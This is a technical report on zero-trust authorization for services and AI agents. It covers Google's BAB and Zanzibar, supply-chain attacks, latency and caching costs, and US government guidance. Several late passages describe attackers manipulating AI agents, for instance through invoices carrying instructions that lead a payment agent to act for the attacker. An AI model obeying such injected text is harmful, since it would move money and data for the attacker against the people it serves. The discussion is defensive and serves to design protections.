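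Suppose a user named Maria opens Gmail, which needs her address book:

1. Her request arrives at the Google Front End, the gateway that faces the internet, which forwards it to Gmail over ALTS.
2. Gmail passes her login credential to a central identity service. The service verifies it and returns a ticket in her name.
3. Gmail sends Contacts a request over ALTS, with the ticket attached.
4. Contacts, the storage service in this example, makes four checks and returns the address book only if all of them pass.

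| Check at the storage service | A request it would stop |
|---|---|
| The caller's certificate is valid and not revoked | One from a program that never passed BAB |
| The caller may use this service and present tickets | One from a video service that has no need for address books |
| The ticket is valid | One from Gmail with an expired ticket |
| The person named in the ticket may see this data | One from Gmail with Maria's ticket, for her neighbor's contacts |

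Because of the first check, Contacts doesn't have to examine the code behind each request. A valid certificate implies that the caller is on a trusted machine and passed BAB, much as a BeyondCorp device tier reflects an earlier inspection of a laptop. If Contacts has to call another service, it forwards the ticket, and that service makes its own checks.

An intruder who took over Gmail could use only the tickets of people using it at the time, though that might be a great many people. The ticket also identifies Maria but not her request, so the intruder could probably request other data that both she and Gmail are allowed to see.

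The payments service could use a ticket like this to tell the finance director from the intern. Google doesn't use these tickets everywhere. Its cloud services typically call one another through service agents, which are accounts for software, without a ticket for the user.

### Exceptions and emergencies

Google wrote in June 2024 that "the majority" of its production workloads, including the services most critical to its security, ran programs and settings built from reviewed code. Every service on Borg must have a BAB policy, but a service with no access to sensitive data may require only that its code is traceable, or turn BAB off. In rare cases, Google also approves exceptions for other services. Some machine learning code changes too often for a person to review every version before it runs, so Google uses other controls there. Google gives no figures for how many services have exceptions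 or how many bad deployments BAB has blocked.

Service owners at first ran BAB in an audit-only mode. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report that this exposed problems such as outdated software, but left the operations team spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now typically enforces the policy on new projects almost immediately, after a brief trial to check the rules. Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, so fixing problems after launch is a lot of work. Lees and Chuvakin still advise other companies to begin with a dry run, which makes sense for systems that are already in use.

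In an outage, engineers may need to run code that nobody has reviewed. They can override BAB by setting an emergency flag and giving a reason. BAB logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. An attacker with an engineer's account could use the same flag, so somebody has to investigate each alert quickly. Spradlin and colleagues warn that overrides must be rare, or nobody will be able to pick out the malicious ones.

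BAB would also achieve little if an engineer could log in to a server and alter a running program. Google has therefore removed direct remote logins to production machines for most staff. They send commands through a proxy instead, and a second person approves each command before it runs. For the most critical services, even emergency access needs another person's approval. The only exception is when Google has locked itself out of its own systems. It keeps the keys for that situation offline, on tamper-resistant hardware, and records everything done with them.

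### What another company can copy

Google contributed the main ideas of BAB to Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public specification. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above Level 0. Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform, which guards against tampering during the build. SLSA version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for how a company manages and reviews its source code.

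Companies that use Kubernetes can enforce such requirements with an admission controller, which accepts or refuses a program before Kubernetes runs it. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers a controller that checks signatures and provenance, described in *Kubernetes Policy Controller*. Google sells a version of Binary Authorization for its own Kubernetes service. Guo's *Deploy only what you trust* introduced it as a way to run only signed and authorized images.

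The manufacturer could have its build system sign every image and have Kubernetes refuse unsigned ones. Lees and Chuvakin recommend enforcing this rule first, and it would keep the dishonest employee's version out of the cluster. On Borg, one controller both starts the program and issues its certificate, but the manufacturer uses Kubernetes to start programs and SPIRE to issue certificates. To tie certificates to verified images, it could let only its release system edit the registration entry, and have that system verify an image's provenance before registering the digest. Many ordinary servers have a standard security chip that can seal credentials much as Titan does, although Google considers Titan better at measuring low-level firmware.

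Google's uniformity is harder to copy. Most of its teams already shared a code repository, review process, build system and deployment system, and reviews were routine. A company where each team has its own tools would have to standardize them first or write separate checks for each team's tools. Spradlin and colleagues say that provenance-based policies may not make sense for a small organization with little insider risk. The manufacturer probably needs mandatory reviews and signed builds for the services that handle money, and can leave the rest for later.

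### Valid provenance for malicious code

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages had valid provenance records. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the attackers got them:

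1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured automated process ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release process later used.
3. During a release, the planted code copied an identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and the build platform, so a rule that required all three would have accepted the packages. The platform met only SLSA level 2. A level 3 platform must prevent builds from adding files to each other's caches or accessing signing keys, and SLSA argues that this would have prevented the attack. Google says it designed its own build system to isolate builds in this way. A simple alert for packages published by failed release runs would also have helped, because both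 runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure.

A secure build platform builds whatever code it receives, including code with mistakes. Reviewers can miss a flaw, approve a change without reading it properly, or collude with its author. Much of a program's code also comes from outside the company. Google acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls for outside developers' changes to the open-source code it uses. A program's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies.

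The invoice service probably uses an outside library to read PDF files. If that library has a flaw, a criminal could send a bill that exploits it and take control of the running service, which would still have its genuine certificate. BAB's daily check probably wouldn't detect this, because it looks at whether the deployed code and settings comply with the policy, and those have not changed.

Google therefore keeps older kinds of protection around its services. The Google Front End still defends the edge of the network, particularly against floods of traffic meant to overwhelm it. Google says BAB is not sufficient for programs that process untrusted data, and also requires them to run in a sandbox. One such sandbox, gVisor, intercepts a program's calls to the operating system, which gives an intruder inside the program fewer ways to attack the rest of the machine. Sandboxing can reduce efficiency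 by a double-digit percentage, depending on the program. The manufacturer could limit that loss by sandboxing only the PDF reader, which would also keep it away from the invoice service's private key.

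## What does checking every request cost?

Per-request authorization adds delay and uses processor time on every call between the manufacturer's services, while running the invoice service's PDF reader in a sandbox slows down only one task. A failed check can also stop legitimate work. The usual way to make checks faster is to reuse earlier decisions, which may be out of date.

### Encryption is cheap, but reading requests is not

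Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, tested mutual TLS with and without a service mesh. They ran a load generator and a simple web server on a Kubernetes cluster. The server waited 200 milliseconds before each reply to imitate real work. Each test lasted five minutes, at 320, 3,200 or 12,800 requests a second. They mainly measured the 99th percentile, the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. The median followed nearly the same trend.

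When the two programs handled mutual TLS themselves, the 99th-percentile delay rose by at most 3%, but processor and memory use rose by up to 100%. Each connection carried two requests a second, so one handshake probably covered hundreds of requests. A service that opened a new connection for every request would have more overhead.

The meshes add much more overhead. These are the results at 3,200 requests a second between two machines. Linkerd is a sidecar mesh with a lighter proxy than Istio's, and Cilium does much of its work in each machine's operating system.

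| Setup | 99th-percentile delay | Processor cores, both ends |
|---|---|---|
| No mesh, no mutual TLS | 220 ms | 0.20 |
| Istio with sidecars | +370 ms | +1.48 |
| Istio ambient mode | +30 ms | +0.47 |
| Linkerd | +80 ms | +0.37 |
| Cilium | +220 ms | +0.13 |

In sidecar Istio, parsing web requests reduced capacity more than encryption did. Turning off mutual TLS hardly changed how many requests the system could handle, but also turning off the proxies' parsing raised capacity nearly fivefold. Ambient mode did well partly because its node proxies don't parse requests, which is also why they can't enforce the manufacturer's POST rule.

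*Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Cilium, where switching from connection rules to request rules roughly tripled both delay and processor use. Parsing accounted for 62–77% of the added delay, and the receiving service then parses the same request again. The paper's system, also called Meshlib, avoids this duplication by moving the check into a library inside the receiving service. In tests on a sample ticket-booking application with 126 policies across 37 services, it had the lowest end-to-end delay of the four meshes compared. However, all tests ran on one machine, and the prototype supports only Java services. Developers also have to add the library to each service, which is the work that sidecars were meant to spare them.

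Percentages can make the delay look worse than it is. In *MANATEE* (2026), sidecar Istio added 60–75% to the delay, but that was still well below one millisecond. The 370 milliseconds in the table came from a test with 1,600 open connections, and much of it was probably queueing. According to Istio's *Performance and Scalability*, a proxy records data about each request after sending the reply, which delays the next request instead. The manufacturer should therefore test a mesh at its own peak load.

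Vendors' benchmarks need more caution. Linkerd (2025) reported that at 200 requests a second, the 99th-percentile delay with sidecar Istio was 19.9 milliseconds longer than with no mesh and 22.8 milliseconds longer than with Linkerd. These figures would make Linkerd about three milliseconds faster than no mesh, so differences of a few milliseconds in this test are probably noise.

*Benchmarking gRPC Load Balancing on Kubernetes*, from Buoyant, the company behind Linkerd, reports a less favorable median latency of 17 milliseconds with Linkerd, compared with 7 without a mesh. But when the testers slowed down one of five copies of a service, Linkerd handled 9,588 requests a second, compared with 7,817 without a mesh. The proxy can recover some of the time it adds because it can route individual requests.

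Istio's own figures allow an estimate of the processor bill. At 1,000 requests a second, a sidecar uses about 0.20 of a virtual processor, a waypoint 0.25 and a node proxy 0.06. Each call passes through two sidecars, or through two node proxies and possibly a waypoint. Istio's test mesh carries 70,000 requests a second, so if the cost grows in proportion to traffic:

- Sidecars need 70 × 2 × 0.20 = 28 virtual processors.
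- Ambient mode without waypoints needs 70 × 2 × 0.06 = 8.4.
- Ambient mode with waypoints needs 70 × (2 × 0.06 + 0.25) = 25.9.

Most of ambient mode's processor savings disappear once a company wants rules based on request methods and paths. At 50 calls a second, the sidecars handling the invoice service's traffic would use about 0.02 of a processor, which is too little to matter.

### Local engines and remote services

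The proxy or service also has to get a decision on whether to allow each request. At Uber, a central system called Charter stores the access policies and distributes them to the services, which evaluate them with a local library. Evaluating a policy condition takes a few microseconds.

A remote decision service takes milliseconds because each check has to cross the network and often requires a database lookup. Read AI, a company that makes a meeting assistant, checks permissions with the open-source authorization software OpenFGA. Its permission service averages 1.8 milliseconds, with a 99th percentile of 20 milliseconds, at a peak of 5,200 requests a second, according to OpenFGA's *Read AI*.

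Slow checks matter more when a task needs many of them. Suppose an employee searches the company's files and the search page has to check permission for 100 documents at once. The page has to wait for the slowest check. If each check has an independent 1% chance of taking more than 20 milliseconds, about 63% of searches (1 − 0.99^100) will take longer than 20 milliseconds.

A local engine suits the manufacturer's payment rule because the supplier list and the $10,000 limit easily fit in memory. It works much less well for permissions on billions of separate documents, because every service would need a current copy of all those permissions. A badly designed check can also take far longer than a network trip. OpenFGA reports that Headspace, a meditation app, cut authorization time for its AI companion from 10–15 seconds to 10–15 milliseconds.

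### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

Zanzibar is the remote service that checks permissions for Google Drive, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other Google applications. It stores each permission as a short entry (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). For example, `folder:contracts#viewer@57` means user 57 may view the contracts folder. An entry can also name a group, and groups can contain other groups, so one check may require many lookups.

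In December 2018, Zanzibar held more than two trillion entries, with full copies in over 30 locations. It handled more than 10 million queries a second on over 10,000 servers, and permission checks alone peaked at 4.2 million a second. Over one week, the delay for routine checks peaked at about 3 milliseconds at the median, 20 at the 99th percentile and 93 at the 99.9th.

Pang and colleagues also report availability above 99.999% for three years. They count a routine check as successful if the answer arrives within five seconds, so a four-second check counts even though an employee waiting for a folder to open might consider it an outage. They exclude requests from applications over their quota.

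Copies of the data in so many places can't all be current at every moment. Suppose the finance director removes a contractor from a shared file at 10:00:00, and a colleague adds a supplier's new bank details to it at 10:00:05. A copy of Zanzibar's data that is only current to 9:59:58 still lists the contractor, so a check against it would reveal the new details. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Zanzibar prevents it as follows:

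1. When the colleague saves the bank details, the file service asks Zanzibar whether the colleague may edit the file. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token, called a zookie, that encodes the time of the check.
2. The file service stores the zookie with the new version of the file.
3. When the contractor tries to open the file, the file service sends the zookie along with its permission check.
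4. Zanzibar has to use permissions at least as recent as the zookie. It fetches newer data if the nearest copy is too old, finds that the director has removed the contractor, and refuses.

The method relies on a database whose timestamps always put the removal before the edit. A check with a zookie less than ten seconds old often requires a slow round trip to another region, but checks with older zookies are about a hundred times more common.

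The guarantee covers only new content. For a few seconds after the removal, the contractor might still be able to open the old version, which he could already have read. A payment has no harmless old version, so the manufacturer should always check payments against the latest permissions, as Zanzibar does for edits.

Amazon's access management service handles a much larger load than Zanzibar did in 2018. IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025) reports 1.2 billion calls a second in June 2025, up from around 400 million in 2021. A summary of a later Amazon talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, reports two billion authorization decisions a second. AuthZed, which sells a system modeled on Zanzibar, ran its own load test at one million requests a second over 100 billion stored relationships. Its *Google-Scale Authorization* reports a 95th-percentile delay of 5.76 milliseconds.

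### Five checks in a row

Suppose a payment passes through five services, each with its own decision service, and each decision service works 99.99% of the time. If they fail independently, all five are up together about 99.95% of the time (0.9999^5). Over 30 days (43,200 minutes), there are about 22 minutes when at least one is down, compared with about 4.3 minutes for a single decision service.

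The manufacturer could therefore reduce expected payment downtime by having all five services share one decision service. But when the shared service failed, payroll, purchasing and everything else that relied on it would stop too. Local engines avoid this as long as they can keep working with the last rules they received, but a bad rule sent to all of them can still make them fail together.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025

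Google Cloud had a failure of this kind in 2025. Its Service Control system checks whether requests to Google's programming interfaces (APIs) comply with policies and quotas. It runs separately in each region, but the regions share policy data. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report:

1. On May 29, Google released code for a new quota check, one region at a time. The code couldn't handle blank fields, but no policy had used it yet, so the rollout didn't reveal the bug.
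2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, someone added a policy with unintended blank fields. The database copied it worldwide within seconds.
3. Service Control read the policy in every region, crashed, restarted and crashed again.
4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had switched off the faulty check everywhere.
5. In some large regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. The region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

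GitLab's *Incident Review* reports that the outage affected GitLab's services for 2 hours and 56 minutes. Ventrata warned its customers that some checkout orders and payments might not go through. Google's status page was also down, so its first public report came about an hour after the crashes began. According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, the failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. It mainly affected requests that needed a new check.

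Google had released the code gradually, but not the data that triggered the bug. It promised to release such data in stages from then on, with time to detect problems. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, wonders whether regions working from different data in the meantime will cause a future outage.

Releasing rule changes in stages slows the spread of a faulty rule, but it also delays the removal of an attacker's access, which should take effect everywhere immediately. The manufacturer could use separate channels for general rule changes and emergency blocks. Its security team could block a named caller everywhere at once with a simple, regularly tested command, while changes to the general rules went out in stages.

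### Fail open or fail closed

When a check can't get an answer, it can fail open and let the request through, or fail closed and refuse it. After the outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, because the worst result is usually that some customers exceed their quotas for a while. It would be dangerous for a check on who may read a file. Zanzibar's client applications have to deny access when they get no answer.

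Failing closed is clearly the better choice for the manufacturer. Suppose an attacker controls the sales laptop and the payment check is down for 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the check fails open, the attacker could send a $9,500 payment every ten seconds, for a total of 960 payments and $9.12 million. If it fails closed, the manufacturer has to delay four or five of its usual 40 daily payments.

Some requests should be allowed when the check can't be completed. A hospital might let doctors open a patient's allergy record during an outage and review the log afterwards, because refusing access could do more harm than a breach of privacy.

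A company can sometimes avoid the choice by having a second way to check. If Meshlib loses its connection to Cilium's control system, Cilium goes back to enforcing the rules in its proxy, which makes requests slower. The payments service could also rely on a recent decision for a few minutes, although it would then miss any change made during the outage.

### How long a revoked permission keeps working

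Caching, or reusing a recent decision, also saves time when everything is working. Suppose the invoice service calls the payments service 20 times a second to look up bills, and the payments service reuses each decision for 60 seconds. One decision then covers 1,200 calls. But if the manufacturer revokes the permission just after the payments service stores it, the invoice service can still make up to 1,200 more calls.

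When a service caches an authorization decision, it can keep allowing calls after the caller's access has been revoked. The number of calls exposed this way is the call rate multiplied by the time the old decision remains in use. At 20 calls per second, a 60-second cache could expose the payments service to 1,200 such calls. A five-second cache would reduce that to 100, but the service would need 12 times as many fresh decisions.

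Delays in enforcing a revocation can add up across different parts of the system. If the payments service accepts a five-minute token in its last second and then caches the decision for another minute, a revoked caller could keep access for about six minutes, or 7,200 calls. The service can avoid the extra minute by never caching a decision beyond the token's expiry. BeyondCorp's precomputed device tiers and mutual TLS connections that stay open for 30 minutes create similar delays.

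Short lifetimes limit how long outdated permissions keep working, just as they do for stolen credentials, but pushed revocation is faster. With pushed revocation, the system that holds the permissions sends each change to the enforcement points immediately. If a change arrives within one second, the revoked caller can make about 20 more calls instead of 1,200.

The sender of a policy update needs to know that it arrived. In Meshlib, each update has a number, which the library confirms after installing the update. Mostafaei and Van Liempd also have the library refuse callers it can't identify, including new ones whose details haven't reached it yet. An enforcement point that loses its connection may miss a revocation, so cached permissions should still expire on their own.

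Continuous access evaluation applies the same idea to tokens and login sessions. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, has defined common messages so that it can work between companies. Suppose an employee has a token that is valid for an hour, and the security team disables the account after ten minutes. The identity provider sends the payments service a signed notice, and the payments service rejects the employee's next request even though the token has 50 minutes left. This works only with services that can receive and act on these notices.

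### The same sums for AI agents

The delay from a single check matters less for AI agents, because language models are slow compared with policy checks. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) tested signed tokens that record who delegated a task to an agent. Verifying a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds in one programming language and 0.189 milliseconds in another. In a run with several agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the tokens added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of a total that works out to about 2.7 seconds. If an agent needs three seconds to choose its next step, a 20-millisecond remote check adds about 0.7%.

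*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports at most 0.03 milliseconds of added decision time for a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. The gateway runs on a separate machine, so the network trip probably adds more time than the decision. Kodathala argues that the separation is necessary because an attacker who manipulates the agent could also get around a check inside the agent's process. A local engine beside the payments service would also meet that requirement, since the agent doesn't control it.

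Wrongly refusing requests may be more expensive than the delay from checking them. In simulated banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served an attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Someone has to sort out each wrong refusal, and their time costs far more than a few milliseconds of computing.

Agents can also greatly increase the number of checks. If 5,000 employees each search the company's files once a minute, and each search needs 100 permission checks, the system has to handle about 8,300 checks a second. If each employee instead has an agent that searches every three seconds, the total rises to about 167,000, which is 32 times Read AI's peak but only 4% of Zanzibar's. AuthZed says its software already checks permissions for OpenAI when ChatGPT searches companies' files, which cover more than 37 billion documents.

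Peak load can be far higher than the average, because agents often work in bursts. If a scheduler starts all 5,000 agents at 9:00 and they search in the same second, they need 500,000 checks at once. Zanzibar handles bursts by combining identical requests that arrive together and by slowing down applications that exceed their quota. The manufacturer should give its agents a separate quota, so that a burst from them doesn't delay everyone else's checks.

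Retries can make an outage worse. Agents that normally search every three seconds but retry every second after an error would triple the load while the decision service was recovering. According to Google's report, a similar rush slowed recovery in its larger regions. The standard remedy is for each caller to wait longer after each failure, with some randomness so that callers don't all retry at once. Programmers should build this into the software that sends the agent's calls, because the model might otherwise retry immediately.

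If decisions are cached for 60 seconds, an agent that makes a call every three seconds can make about 20 calls after its permission is revoked, compared with 1,200 for the busy invoice service. But 5,000 agents using the same revoked permission could make 100,000 calls. The manufacturer can make a fresh decision for every payment an agent requests, because the check takes little time compared with the model's work. It can reserve caching for document searches, which create most of the load.

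## What have governments required for non-person entities?

US federal agencies have been under orders to adopt zero trust since 2021, whereas a manufacturer can decide how strictly to check its own programs. The orders set firm deadlines for changing how employees log in, but most of the detail about software callers is in guidance that agencies don't have to follow.

In May 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 required agencies to plan a move to zero trust. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then set tasks for civilian agencies in its *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), also known as memorandum M-22-09. OMB organized the tasks around the Zero Trust Maturity Model, in which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes stages of progress in five areas. Military systems come under a separate strategy, dated October 21, 2022 (DoD, 2022),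 and the National Security Agency (NSA) has since published guidelines for carrying it out.

| Document | What it asks for | Deadline | Non-person entities | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028 | Zero trust plans; multi-factor authentication; encryption of stored and moving data | 60 days for the plans, 180 days for the rest | Encryption covers their traffic | Almost all of 22 audited agencies have plans |
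| M-22-09 | Stronger logins, encrypted traffic, device inventories | September 30, 2024 | Not named in the body of the memo | Gaps in the plans of 17 of the 22 |
| CISA's maturity model | Progress in five areas | None of its own | "Applications and workloads" is one area | Some agencies have not finished rating their systems |
| Defense Department strategy | 91 target-level activities, then 61 advanced ones | September 30, 2027, then fiscal 2032 | Department's architecture covers devices and applications | Under ten months to the first deadline |
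| NSA guidelines | Steps for reaching the target level | None of their own | Continuous checks on every one | More phases planned |

### Strict rules for employees, encryption for software

M-22-09 requires employees, contractors and partners to log in with a method that resists phishing, such as a government ID card or a security key. A fake website can trick someone into typing a code from a text message, so agencies had to stop accepting these codes for routine access. They also had to consider at least one fact about the user's device, such as whether it has the latest patches. An auditor can test the login rule by trying to log in with a texted code.

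The body of OMB's memo never mentions non-person entities or service accounts. For scripts and command-line tools, OMB asks only that a human be able to authenticate through them.

The firmest rule for software requires agencies to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's main protocol, for all web and API traffic, including traffic within their own networks. HTTPS normally identifies only the server, so an agency could comply even if its invoice service logged in with a password that had been stored in a file for ten years.

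Another rule could make that password more dangerous. OMB gave agencies a year to remove from all their systems any policy that forces regular password changes, because such policies lead people to choose weaker passwords. This makes sense for employees, who also have a second proof of identity. But a service account may have only the password, so if an agency applied the rule to service accounts too, a stolen password could keep working indefinitely.

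Two broader statements in the memo do cover software. OMB wants agencies to authenticate all traffic "as soon as practicable" and to evaluate every request for access. But the authentication goal has no deadline, and the specific network tasks that follow require only encryption. OMB also asks agencies to "work toward" replacing running programs with new versions instead of editing them by hand. This makes programs harder to tamper with but does not help establish a program's identity.

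OMB was able to write precise requirements. For example, it gave each agency a year to make at least one internal application safely available over the public internet without a VPN. Its focus on employees was reasonable in 2022, since phishing was a common way for attackers to get in and OMB called the memo a starting point. The Change Healthcare attackers, after all, entered through a portal that did not require a second proof of identity.

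### The Defense Department's 2027 deadline

The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, has a longer list. FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026) counts 152 activities, 91 for the target level and 61 for the advanced level. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* gives September 30, 2027 as the date for the 91 target-level activities. DoD's *ZT Execution Roadmap Update* describes three courses of action for reaching the target level, the first of which is to upgrade existing systems.

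The military's wording is much better for software callers. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) and *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) both call for continuous authentication and authorization of every person, every device or other non-person entity, and every application. The password in the file would be hard to defend under this wording, because a single login with a fixed secret is not continuous authentication.

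However, NSA (2026) did not release the instructions for Phase One and Phase Two, which follow Discovery and complete the target level, until January 30, 2026. That left 20 months to carry them out, although the department had listed the activities earlier. In May, NSA (2026) launched a web page for the guidelines and promised further phases.

Identity is still a weak point. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, the Defense Information Systems Agency was looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide system for managing identities and access. The agency called this system the "critical first layer" of the department's zero trust architecture. The Air Force was already connecting its software to an existing identity system, but the department-wide one was still at the prototype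 stage with less than eleven months to go, which puts the deadline in doubt.

Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, covers a data breach reported before the deadline at Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, and quotes experts who call zero trust a moving target rather than an end state. One breach isn't enough to tell whether the 91 activities would have stopped it.

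SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* reported that a second version of the department's strategy, expected around March 2026, would also cover weapons, industrial equipment and internet-connected devices. These are all non-person entities, and many will be harder to update than an invoice program on a server.

### Agencies that can't list their callers

The best evidence on the civilian agencies is *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026), in which Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the plans of 22 agencies with selected OMB and NIST guidance. By August 2026, almost two years after OMB's deadline, five agencies had fully addressed that guidance and 17 had not. Officials cited shortages of staff and money, among other reasons. GAO made 40 recommendations. Thirteen of the 17 agencies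 agreed with theirs, and four neither agreed nor disagreed.

GAO's most important recommendations for software callers told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to finish what NIST calls identifying actors. Rose and colleagues count non-person entities that act on their own among the users an agency has to know about. An agency that hasn't identified its actors therefore probably can't list all its service accounts, let alone show which of them still use stored passwords.

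Health and Human Services received six recommendations, including one to fully document a department-wide plan and one to identify its assets. Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, still had to finish rating its most important systems on CISA's maturity model.

GAO audited plans, so its figures don't measure security directly. An agency's services may be better or worse protected than its plan suggests. GAO acknowledges that agencies are still implementing zero trust despite the gaps. But an incomplete inventory weakens the controls themselves, because the policy engine relies on it.

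AI agents add to the inventory problem. In August 2026, senior intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). If one agency's agent asks another agency for records, the second agency may have no standard way to tell whose agent it is.

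### What NIST demonstrated

An agency that wanted to do better could borrow from NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, finalized in 2025 as SP 1800-35. NIST sorted its demonstrations into eight use cases. Four cover callers with different kinds of ID, from an organization's own accounts to guests with none. Another, Use Case G, covers interactions between services.

The choice of products shows the same emphasis on people. Many of the 19 builds use policy engines from companies such as Okta, Ping Identity and Microsoft, whose products mainly manage employees' logins. One build is closer to what the manufacturer needs. It pairs Amazon's Verified Access, which controls access to applications, with VPC Lattice, which connects services and can apply access rules to the calls between them.

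Agencies can copy the working design from a successful demonstration, but they do not have to, because NIST states that its practice guides are neither regulations nor mandatory practices. The demonstrations also ran in a laboratory, where engineers know every service in advance. GAO's findings suggest that several departments do not know all of their services.

### NIST's warning about software agents in 2020

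NIST's 2020 guide (Rose et al.) has a short passage on non-person entities that help run a zero trust system. These are AI and other software agents that manage security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. Such an agent might change the rules in the policy engine. The passage raises three problems.

1. **Authentication.** How these agents prove their identity to the policy engine and policy administrator was "an open issue."
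2. **False decisions.** An agent may mistake a harmless action for an attack, or an attack for normal activity. Rose and colleagues recommend reviewing its mistakes and regularly retuning it.
3. **Manipulation.** An attacker may induce an agent to do something that the attacker has no permission to do. The agent may also log in with just an API key, a fixed string that works like a password, where a human administrator would need a second proof of identity.

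Engineers have made the most progress on the first problem. An AI agent can get a short-lived certificate from SPIRE just as the invoice service does, so it no longer needs a fixed key.

Retuning suits a program that classifies events as attacks or normal activity, because an administrator can count its errors and adjust a threshold. An AI agent also chooses what to do next, so it can make mistakes that nobody thought to count. Past error rates predict poorly how the agent will behave when an attacker writes new text to mislead it.

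The third problem has grown the most. Rose and colleagues wrote that an attacker who could "interact with the agent" might trick it. In 2020, that usually meant reaching a security tool inside the organization. The manufacturer's AI agent will read every bill that arrives, so anyone who can email an invoice can interact with it. Because the agent can request payments, it is worth tricking even if it doesn't administer the security system.

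### NIST's questions about AI agents

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing AI agents. A month later, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems with commercial products, proposed a project on agents' identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) invited comments on the proposal until April 2.

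Besides general questions about how organizations use agents, the paper has five groups of questions. They include these:

- **Identification:** Should an agent keep one identity, or have a new one for each task?
- **Authentication:** What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should an organization issue, update and revoke its keys?
- **Authorization:** How can an organization apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do?
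- **Auditing:** How can records tie an agent's action to the human who authorized it?
- **Prompt injection:** What prevents it, and what limits the damage once it has happened?

Authorization is probably the hardest question for the manufacturer. The old invoice service only had to create payments, so one rule could describe its job. An agent might also search old emails for a missing order number, ask a supplier to correct a bill or look up a contract. If the manufacturer allows only the steps it can foresee, the agent will fail at some legitimate tasks, but allowing everything the agent might need means a manipulated agent can do much more harm.

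Booth and colleagues also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources. An employee might have permission to ask the agent a question but not to see all the data used to answer it.

The paper mostly proposes reusing existing standards. OAuth and OpenID Connect would carry permissions and identities, and SPIFFE could identify the running agent. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, could create an agent's account and delete it later. Next Generation Access Control could hold the access rules and update them in response to events. The newest of these standards, the Model Context Protocol, gives AI models a common way to find and use outside tools and relies on OAuth for authorization.

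The proposed use cases are agents for everyday office work, for security, and for developing and deploying software. The security use case again covers the automated administrators described in the 2020 guide. All three are set inside an organization, which can monitor both the agent and the systems it uses. The first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help the manufacturer decide whether to answer an unknown supplier's agent.

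NIST has since published more material, but none of it is an order. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October as the second blog post in a series. Between the two, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for API access. These guidelines may matter sooner for software than the blog posts, because programs and agents already use such tokens every day.

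### Advice from five countries

The most specific government advice on AI agents so far is Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Australia's cyber agency wrote it with CISA, the NSA, and the national cyber security centers of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend that:

- Each agent has an identity of its own, with its own keys or certificates.
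- Agents use mutual TLS for every call to a service or to another agent.
- Organizations keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that are missing from it.
- A central policy decision point checks identity and permission for each request.
- An agent presents fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.
- People approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators decide which actions those are.

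The guidance recommends mutual TLS to ensure non-repudiation, which means that a caller can't later deny having sent a request, but mutual TLS alone doesn't ensure this. The caller's signature proves who opened the connection, but both sides then protect the requests with shared keys. The payments service could therefore invent a request, so its records alone would not convince an outsider that the agent had sent it. Signing each instruction, which the agencies also recommend for authorized commands, would fix this.

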